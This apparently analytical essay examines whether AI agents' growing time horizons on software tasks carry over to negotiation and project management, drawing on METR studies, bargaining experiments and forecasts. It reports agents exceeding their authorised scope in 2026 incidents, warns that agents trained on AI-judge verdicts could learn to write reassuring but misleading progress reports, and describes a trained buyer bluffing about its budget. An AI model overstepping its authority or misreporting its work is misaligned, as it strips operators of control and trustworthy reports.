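The most impressive finished project is a port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Agents translated its 535,496 lines into the programming language Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised the work, which used about 50 agent workflows.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than an engineer can read. Supervision must have relied mostly on Bun's existing test suite, which could show whether each translated part still behaved like the original. The old program also specified in detail what the new one should do, and it kept working in the meantime, so a failed attempt wasted only time and computing. The work could also be split into many parts for agents to do at once.

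The port is strong evidence that a project's length and size alone no longer stop agents. However, few office projects have a complete specification, and automated tests can't check work such as a caterer's.

### How often people step in

OpenAI and Anthropic use agents more intensively than almost any other company, and people still supervise the work at both. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported on agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a researcher four to eight hours. Over half of the successful ones had needed human intervention. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, people's help more than doubled the number of successes. The figure doesn't show how much help researchers gave, which could range from answering one question to rewriting the experiment.

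Anthropic instead measures who leads the work. It rates Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the growth is more informative than the exact share. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because an agent can lead a project and still need a person to step in.

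Agents need supervision to keep them within their authority as well as to check the quality of their work. In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect security boundaries and added automatic checks that block harmful responses. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The catering agent would similarly exceed its authority if it signed with B at $15.60 to get the job done. More capable agents will make fewer clumsy mistakes, but they may still ignore a limit that prevents them from finishing a task.

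### Teams of agents

A large project usually needs several agents, or agents and people, to share the work. *CooperBench* (2026) gives two coding agents different features to add to the same program. The features can conflict, so the agents have to coordinate. On average, the two agents succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that built both features. They showed faults that would also be serious in a project manager: they sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments to each other, and were often wrong about what the other was doing.

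Adding agents works better when each has a separate job. In Anthropic's shop, a third agent designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods. It did much better than the manager, partly because it left Claudius free to focus on food and drinks. Andon Labs divides the work in its newer businesses similarly, with a lead agent above others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, according to Fortune (2026).

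The reviewing agent in the Remote Labor Index also seems to help, whereas Seymour Cash didn't. One likely reason is that the reviewer opens the files and takes its own screenshots instead of relying on the other agent's account.

It's harder to judge how agents work with people, because Andon Labs' shops are only two cases. In both, employees made up for the agent's lack of memory and local knowledge, which took time they could have spent on customers. Andon Labs also guarantees the employees' pay, and staff whose income depended on Luna's decisions would have more reason to argue with it or exploit it.

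### More code, but not many more releases

In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Some of the extra code may have little value, but releases would lag behind even if all of it were good, because people also have to decide what to build, review the code and agree on when to publish it. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls to 77% (64% + 36%/2.8), which allows 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. Faster coding can therefore make work with other people a larger part of the job.

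Large firms are adopting agents anyway. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that freelancers haven't simply lost their work to agents either. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but it is plausible, because a client who can get a first draft from an agent may still pay a person to find its mistakes.

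## Do gains in software carry over to work with people?

METR measures time horizons on computer tasks that involve no other people, so they are a guide to negotiation and project management only if gains in software carry over to work with people. Some gains probably do, since agents have improved at messy software tasks about as fast as at tidy ones, and their horizons have grown exponentially in several other fields. But models probably improve fastest at tasks where a program can score the result, which is possible for bargaining over a price but not for much of project management.

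### The argument for transfer

The argument runs like this:

- Time horizons on software tasks grow exponentially.
- They grow because models get better at general skills, such as planning, reasoning and recovering from mistakes.
- Negotiation and project management require the same skills.
- Agents will therefore improve at negotiation and project management at a similar rate.

The exponential growth is well supported. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and newer models have improved faster.

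To explain the growth, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model, and labeled each failure with one main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept repeating an action that didn't work | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up or submitted an answer too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made an error in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Chose a poor plan or the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
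| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 12 to 2 suggests a general improvement. An agent that stops retrying a broken command might also stop calling a caterer who never answers. The evidence for better planning is weaker. Bad plans caused a slightly larger share of o1's failures, but o1 was failing at harder tasks, so it may still have been the better planner.

Kwa and colleagues also noticed two weaknesses that matter for work with people. Agents tended to guess how an unfamiliar program worked and read its manual only after getting an error. They also did badly when they had no easy way to check their answers. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, and every attempt to get information about it carried a penalty. Finding caterer B's lowest price is a similar problem. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, but much newer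 models had the same trouble in TERMS-Bench.

It's less clear that software and work with people require the same skills. Having time to reason helps agents on the phone and in travel planning as well as in programming, which suggests some overlap. But GPT-5.2 ranked below GPT-5 as a negotiator in *PieArena*, despite having a longer time horizon.

### Messy tasks are harder, but agents improve at them too

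Kwa and colleagues tested part of the argument with their list of 16 messiness factors. Two contractors and a researcher rated about a hundred of the longer tasks in METR's original suite. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR then compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from its length alone. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The catering job scores at least 10 by a rough count, almost 7 points above the average task, which would lower an agent's success rate by about 55 percentage points. An agent with a 50% chance of success at a typical task of that length would then have a chance below zero, so the relationship can't stay linear that far. METR had no tasks that messy.

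AI agents improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

This is probably the best evidence for transfer, but it covers only some kinds of messiness. A task might score points for messiness because the agent has a limited number of guesses or can't check its answer. No task required the agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. The result therefore suggests that progress continues when feedback is poor, but not necessarily when the agent has to respond to other people, such as a caterer who changes her price.

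People and agents can also find different kinds of messiness difficult. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a set of documents, gave the files meaningless names, and no longer told the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the "AR report", found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. Some things that make office work hard for people, such as a badly organised inbox, may not make it much harder for an agent.

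### Lower horizons and slower growth

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the organisation's method to nine existing benchmarks and looked at self-driving cars separately. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
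|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

A shorter horizon and a slower doubling time have very different consequences. Suppose the horizon for managing projects is 64 times shorter than the one for software, a gap of six doublings. If the project horizon doubles every four months, it reaches today's software horizon in two years. If it doubles every 20 months, that takes ten years, and software moves further ahead in the meantime.

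Computer use looks like a case of the shorter delay. METR put agents' horizon there about two years behind software, though growing at a similar rate. The median task on the OSWorld benchmark takes people 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one narrow weakness causes most failures, fixing it can raise the horizon quickly. Negotiation might have a weakness like that, such as conceding too early, but project management seems to go wrong in many ways.

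Self-driving is the more worrying comparison because it improved the most slowly of the fields METR measured, and it is the only one in which the system has to respond to other people while they respond to it. It is also the only one METR measured outside a benchmark. But the data covers only Tesla, whose cars don't run on a language model, and one company's progress on a physical task is a poor guide to how quickly agents will improve at phone calls and emails.

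METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it looked mostly at things AI is relatively good at. It notes that the benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Developers may also build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is elsewhere.

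For some work, a time horizon may not make sense. METR found that o1 did about as well on the expensive jobs in a set of freelance programming jobs as on the cheap ones. In a January 2026 METR note on the time horizon's limitations, one of the main researchers behind the measure writes that he still doesn't know why.

### Practice with a program that keeps score

The main objection to the transfer argument concerns how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Human raters can provide the score, but they are slow and expensive. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. Verifiable rewards let a model practise on a huge scale.

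Kwa and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with automatic scoring may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. If so, there is less reason to expect the same growth in tasks without automatic scoring. They also point out that the boost could be temporary if companies have already made the easiest gains.

The same problem affects the tests. METR argues in its January note that anything a program can grade can also serve as a training task. To make an automatic test that doesn't overstate real-world ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard.

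The note also says that a very long horizon would be hard to interpret for work with people. If an agent reached a three-year horizon, METR couldn't tell whether the agent could do a three-year project with no feedback or only with a manager's usual feedback. This is close to the difference between the unsupervised claim and the approval claim. The note adds that some work is worth automating only above a 98% success rate, and that an agent that needs half as many interventions may not save half the labour, because the remaining failures are harder to fix.

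### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Even in software, automatic scores can overstate how well agents perform. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to use. Even code that worked often had poor formatting, insufficient tests or other quality problems.

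A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers from three projects review 296 code changes written by five models. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project), without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Most of the changes had already passed the automatic tests.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI's changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic scoring.

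The difference in growth rates is much less certain. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the maintainers' scores rose faster. So although the study provides strong evidence that automatic tests overstate what agents can do, there is little evidence in it that they also overstate how fast agents improve.

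The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written for one fix may reject other correct ones. This was rare in METR's sample. Of the 27 issues METR checked, only one had a change that the tests rejected but maintainers would have accepted.

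Programmers have tests that catch some faults, but a project plan can meet every deadline on paper and still fail because the person responsible for one of the steps never agreed to do it.

### Teaching a small model to bargain

Negotiation offers a reply to the objection, because profit is a number that a program can compute. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used it to train a buyer. When the buyer makes a deal, its reward is

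*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

*B* is the most the buyer may pay, *P* is the agreed price, and *C* is the seller's cost. When a good deal is possible, the reward is the buyer's share of the surplus. A negotiation that ends without a deal earns 0. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's limit, any deal earns a negative reward, so the buyer does best to walk away. Offering more than the limit ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

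The researchers started with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with leading models. It practised buying 802 products listed on Amazon, with an untrained copy of itself as the seller. A program stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

The buyer's strategy changed several times over 60 rounds of training. It began by offering almost its full budget. By round 12 it had learned to open very low, and for the next eight rounds the seller often refused to make a deal. It then made more reasonable offers and closed more deals. After round 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time it kept the seller talking and still closed about 90% of the possible deals.

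For example, both versions of the model tried to buy a beauty product listed at $70, with a spending limit of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its next turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25, and then bought the product for $30.

The table shows average rewards for 128 products that the model hadn't seen in training. The stubborn seller had instructions to refuse nearly every offer.

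| Buyer | Parameters | Usual seller | GPT-5.4 as seller | Stubborn seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 30 billion | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | not published | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 671 billion | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 30 billion | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.37 |

The trained model got almost twice the reward of GPT-5.4, although both closed about 92% of their negotiations with the usual seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained model closed only 75% of its negotiations, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%. The published rewards for that test don't quite fit these deal rates. If the trained model's reward of 0.41 covers only completed deals, its average across all negotiations was about 0.31, which is still well ahead of GPT-5.4's.

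Only the small model had practised this exact game, so the comparison with larger models isn't fair. A larger model would probably do even better with the same training. The experiment does show that bargaining can improve very quickly without any progress in software. In this case the training method, rather than the skill, carried over from programming. If AI companies adopt this method for negotiation, agents' results might jump within months instead of doubling at a steady rate.

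### Several buyers and too few messages

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a seller with one product and several possible buyers. Each buyer has a hidden budget and can't see the other conversations. The seller can't send enough messages to bargain fully with everyone. For example, if there are five buyers and the seller can send up to six messages to each but only 15 in total, sending six to each of two buyers leaves three messages for the other three buyers.

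The seller therefore has to divide its effort between finding the buyer with the largest budget and bargaining with the best one so far. Leading models tended to focus too much on the highest current bid, even though a buyer who opens low may be able to pay more. After training with profit as the reward, the seller learned to test several buyers before concentrating on one. Liu and colleagues report that it made substantially more than leading models, including with buyers whose budgets and negotiating styles differed from those in training.

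This is closer to the lunch job, where an agent has to divide its time between three caterers. It also suggests that training can reduce the habit of taking the first offer, which Microsoft found in its simulated market. Deciding whom to call next is a small piece of project management, and here it improved with profit as the only training signal.

### The trouble with simulated sellers

In the single-seller experiment, every counterpart was a language model, so the trained buyer may have learned what makes language models give in. It also succeeded against GPT-5.4, so it didn't just exploit the quirks of Qwen3, but it may still have exploited habits that most language models share. Liu and colleagues blame models' weak bargaining on training that rewards politeness and agreement. A seller with that weakness is an easier opponent than a caterer whose income depends on the price.

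A person might also react differently to a $10 offer for a $70 product. The simulated seller can refuse or quit, but it doesn't get offended, tell other suppliers or remember the buyer next time. The reward doesn't account for these reactions or penalize a failed negotiation. For an office whose notice period ends on Sunday, having no caterer would be much worse than paying an extra dollar.

The reward also encourages bluffing. The trained buyer said it could not go above $30, although its limit was $56. Such bluffing is normal when haggling over a beauty product, but it could damage the working relationship in a year-long catering contract.

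A company could reduce these problems by training against real people, but that would require far more negotiations than caterers would put up with. It could instead use records of past negotiations to make the simulated sellers more realistic, but the records wouldn't show how a caterer would have responded to an offer nobody made.

Outside a simulation, a firm doesn't know the seller's cost, so it can't compute the full reward. It can still compute how far the price is below its own limit, which is enough to rank $14.50 above $14.75.

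### What a program can score in a project

Some parts of managing a project have a verifiable reward, and others have one only in a simulator or none at all. The lunch job contains all of these:

| Part of the job | What a program could score | What the score would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling the tasting | whether everyone is free before the deadline | whether they turn up |
| Ordering the steps | whether B signs before the office gives notice | very little |
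| Staying within budget | the full cost per head | cheaper ingredients later in the year |
| Predicting delays | the predicted date compared with the actual one | whether a reminder would have helped |
| Choosing the caterer | a staff survey, months later | how the other caterers would have done |
| Knowing when to ask the office manager | almost nothing | what she would have wanted to decide herself |

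Agents will probably improve fastest at the parts near the top. A program can generate thousands of scheduling problems and check every answer, much as it can with code. Agents could also practise managing cash and choosing clients in simulated businesses like YC-Bench, which already produce a final balance, but they wouldn't learn to deal with real employees there.

Real projects provide better evidence but far less of it. A price negotiation between two models takes minutes, while the lunch job takes four weeks and produces one result. If it goes badly, the agent may have chosen the wrong caterer, or B's chef may have quit.

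Companies could use another language model to judge the parts of the work that no program can score. Agents could then practice without people grading each attempt, but they would learn to do whatever the judge scores highly. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human experts did. An agent trained on such verdicts could learn to write reassuring progress reports without getting better at managing the project.

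## How far can past growth be projected forward?

If time horizons on software tasks keep doubling every four to seven months, agents will have an 80% chance of completing a week-long software task between August 2027 and July 2028. For work with other people, the same calculation gives dates from 2028 to the 2040s. That date depends mostly on how quickly agents are improving at such work, which nobody has measured.

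### Predicting 2026 from 2025

Time horizons have grown faster than the trend METR published in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes, and METR's trend had horizons doubling every 207 days. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.6, released 346 days after Sonnet, would have had a horizon of about 3.2 hours. METR estimated it at 12 hours.

Measurement error could explain some of the miss, but probably not all of it. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its low end is above the prediction. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the change raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, its horizon on the old tasks would have been 7.7 hours, still more than twice the prediction.

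The old trend did better at an 80% success rate, at least for a while. Sonnet's 80% horizon was probably 10 to 15 minutes, given the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons. The trend predicts growth to 32 to 48 minutes after 346 days, and Opus 4.6 measured 70 minutes, with an interval of 27 to 170. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noticed that Opus 4.6 was roughly on the existing line in METR's 80% chart, even though its 50% horizon had caused a lot of excitement. Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the 80% trend too. The 207-day doubling time predicts an 80% horizon of about an hour at most for May 2026, but METR's estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes, with an interval that starts at 96 minutes.

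A better prediction was available in 2025. METR had noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, which would have given Opus 4.6 a horizon of between 5 and 14 hours. But *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster rate, so a careful forecaster could easily have preferred the longer record and been wrong. Forecasters face the same choice today, because nobody knows whether the pace since 2024 will last.

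### From three hours to a working week

Suppose we want an agent that completes 40-hour tasks 80% of the time. The number of months this takes is

*T* = *D* × log₂(*gL*/*H*)

*D* is the doubling time in months, *L* is the target length of 40 hours, and *H* is the current 80% horizon on software tasks, which is 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. *g* is how many times shorter the horizon is for the kind of work in question than for software, so for software it is 1.

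The horizon for software work therefore needs to double 3.7 times, which would take 15 months at four months per doubling or 26 months at seven. If the horizon for work with people is ten times shorter, which is only an assumption, it needs another 3.3 doublings, which would add 13 or 23 months. The table counts from May 2026 and also includes a hundredfold gap and a doubling time of 20 months, which METR found for Tesla's self-driving cars.

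| 80% horizon in May 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (software) | August 2027 | July 2028 | July 2032 |
| 19 minutes (10 times shorter) | September 2028 | June 2030 | January 2038 |
| 2 minutes (100 times shorter) | October 2029 | May 2032 | August 2043 |

A slow growth rate again matters more than a low starting level, because the doubling time multiplies everything while the gap *g* is inside the logarithm. An agent that starts 100 times lower than software but doubles its horizon every four months reaches 40 hours almost three years before one that starts level with software but doubles every 20 months.

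Errors in today's horizon matter less for the same reason. Across the interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, 96 to 402 minutes, the 15-month figure ranges from 10 to 19 months. Changes in METR's method shift it by a similar amount. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, while METR's newer tasks and corrected curve put it at 49. At four months per doubling, that difference shifts the projection by about three and a half months.

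Replacing the caterer takes perhaps ten hours of work, so it needs fewer doublings than a 40-hour task. With a tenfold gap, the agent would succeed at 80% of jobs of that length by January 2028 at the fast pace, or by April 2029 at the slower one.

### A rising index and a flat line

Not all of the evidence from 2026 fits these projections, but Epoch AI's Capabilities Index fits them well. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It can therefore rank models that were tested on different benchmarks.

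The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so growth has been steady for two years.

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that METR's horizon roughly doubles with every five points on the index. At 14 to 16 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. Naam uses the rule to estimate 80% horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for Astra. If the Astra figure is right, software is ahead of the fastest column in the table, which projects about 6 hours by September. But both estimates are converted from other benchmarks, and testing the models on METR's tasks could produce different results.

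Naam's main evidence, OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks, points the other way. On his reading, agents working without help succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and they did no better in July than over the period as a whole. Four hours is 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks and METR's aren't directly comparable, but he thinks the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

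Part of the flatness may come from failures on easy tasks, which also shortened Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on METR's suite. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time, perhaps because some requests were vague. Such failures can keep the 80% horizon short even while agents get much better at hard tasks. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down.

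OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look much better. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own doubled between March and October. Much of that growth may have come after July, when Naam's data ends. So he offers fairly weak evidence against continued growth, but strong evidence against using METR's horizon to measure what agents can do at work.

Fifteen minutes is about a twelfth of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks, which makes the tenfold gap in the table look reasonable. An agent with a 15-minute horizon in July 2026 would reach 40 hours in December 2028 if its horizon doubled every four months, or in October 2030 if it doubled every seven. The 15-minute figure is for research at an AI company, where most of the work happens on a computer and users know exactly how the agent works. The gap could be much larger for a month of calls to caterers.

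### Why growth might slow down

*METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning caused much of the faster growth since 2024, and that companies can't keep scaling it up at the same rate. A company that spends 2% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 25-fold by raising the share to 50%, without buying more chips. After that, it can double the amount only once more before it needs a larger total budget. The post expects that continuing to expand at the current rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Its best guess is that growth starts to slow in 2026 and returns to one doubling every seven months in 2027.

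A slowdown like that would hardly affect the software projection, because most of the doublings it depends on would happen soon. If the doubling time rose from four months to seven in January 2027, agents would reach 40-hour software tasks in December 2027 instead of August. With a tenfold gap, the same slowdown would move the date from September 2028 to December 2029.

A good reply in the same post is that horizons recently grew about tenfold a year, while the computing power used for training had historically grown three- or fourfold. Progress may therefore depend less on computing power than people thought, and companies might find another method that gives a similar boost. Growth in Epoch AI's index also hadn't slowed by September 2026.

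Progress may also be getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising costs don't slow progress if spending keeps pace, but they make the trend depend on investors.

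For work with people, the most serious of these limits is probably a shortage of practice. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that a model can practise very quickly in a virtual environment, which is how the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

Training an agent on long jobs with real people is slow because the jobs can't be sped up. If each of the 60 training rounds in Liu and colleagues' bargaining experiment had required real four-week catering jobs, the training would have taken more than four and a half years. Running many copies of the model at once wouldn't have shortened it, because each round built on the one before. Using simulated caterers avoids the wait, but the agent then learns how simulated caterers behave, which may differ from how real ones do.

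### Why growth might speed up

AI now helps build AI, so better models could shorten the time to the next ones. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch AI's index 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

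If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months, and agents would reach 40-hour software tasks around the end of 2026.

One company's benchmark scores are limited evidence for projecting growth forward. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that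 METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

The evidence for the acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. This may be why Epoch AI's index shows steady growth. If so, the public trend should steepen as Anthropic releases those models.

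Anthropic employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are often poor judges of their own productivity. But even if these estimates are right, the 12-fold gain has at most roughly doubled the pace of progress, presumably because experiments still need computing power and people still have to choose which ones to run.

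Noahpinion describes the boldest case for acceleration, made by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research could make a similar leap because, like mathematics, it rewards persistence and has many easy gains that nobody has had time to pursue.

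Naam expects superhuman results in formal mathematics too, because a program can check a proof. He doubts that the rest of AI research can be checked that way. He calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. His calculation is compatible with METR's assessment, which came two months later, since research can go twice as fast without the feedback sustaining itself. Even that doubling would change the dates in the table a lot.

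AI progress may not accelerate equally for every kind of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In that case, the tenfold gap between software and other work would grow. An agent might then do a month of programming in an afternoon and still mishandle a caterer's last-minute price increase.

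### Where there is no data

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR has seen no slowdown yet, so it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

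For example, two curves could both start at 3.1 hours in May 2026, with one doubling every four months forever and the other following an S-curve that levels off at 30 hours. By September, the first would reach 6.2 hours and the second 5.6. METR's intervals are far too wide to tell these apart, but the second curve would never reach 40 hours.

The target, an 80% horizon of 40 hours, is also beyond what METR could measure in May. An agent that reached it would probably have a 50% horizon of around 200 hours, or five working weeks, and METR's suite had very few tasks of even 16 hours. METR's newer, longer tasks help, but someone still has to measure how long people take to complete them.

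A curve fitted to software tasks contains no data on bargaining or coordination, so adding more software tasks won't show how fast agents are improving at either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. In place of the missing data, the projections above use an assumed value of *g* and a borrowed doubling time. Both could be wrong, and *g* could change from year to year.

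Phone calls offer a rough check. The best score on τ-voice, the customer-service test, rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to about 80% in November 2026. If success fell with task length as steeply as it typically does on METR's tasks, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled about 3.7 times in 15 months, or once every four months, which is as fast as for software tasks. However, much of the gain came from giving voice models time to reason, which text models already had, so that part may be a one-time catch-up.

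Bargaining scores have been less regular, with some newer models doing worse than older ones. No comparable series of scores exists for coordinating a group of real people over several weeks. Until someone tests several generations of models on the same coordination job, choosing between the table's columns is mostly guesswork.

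## What have forecasters predicted, and how did it turn out?

Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would score on tests, but they have usually expected agents to do things on their own sooner than they did. Mustafa Suleyman, who proposed the $1 million test, has made several forecasts about what agents would do on their own, some of which mention negotiation and project management. He now runs Microsoft's AI division, so he has a commercial interest in agents. There are exceptions to both patterns, and the errors may depend as much on who makes the forecast as on what it is about.

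### From $100,000 to $1 million

In Suleyman's test, an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by selling a product online. It must invent the product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* described these steps in June 2023 and reported that he expected an AI to pass within two years.

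His own wording was more careful. Later in 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that he had called this plausible in two years "with minor human oversight". A person would register the company and manage the bank account, and the AI could do the rest, including writing to manufacturers, negotiating the price and finding a firm to ship the product. His prediction is close to the approval claim, and much of the work he described resembles replacing the caterer.

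A forecast that something is "plausible" is hard to score. A miss would count against Suleyman much more if he meant a 70% chance than if he meant 20%. Fortune's article omits both the hedge and the human oversight, so its readers probably took the forecast as firmer than he intended.

An agent could also pass the test by luck. If it staked everything on a fair bet with a tenfold payout, it would have a 10% chance of ending up with $1 million. The agent has to sell a real product, so it can't simply gamble, but the success of a product launch also depends partly on luck. A single success would therefore be weak evidence of skill unless we knew how many agents had tried. A failure would be weak evidence that an agent lacked skill, since most competent business people couldn't multiply their money by ten in a few months.

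### What had happened by 2025

The two years ended in 2025, and no AI appears to have passed the test. In Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript* (2025), Suleyman and his hosts discussed the test that December as something still to come, and he said that agents "don't really work yet".

The 2023 forecast was roughly right that parts of the job would work by then, but wrong about the whole job. GPT-5, released in August 2025, bargained about as well as trained business students, and Pactum's software had negotiated with suppliers for years. But Claude lost money running Anthropic's office shop in spring 2025, even though people restocked the fridge.

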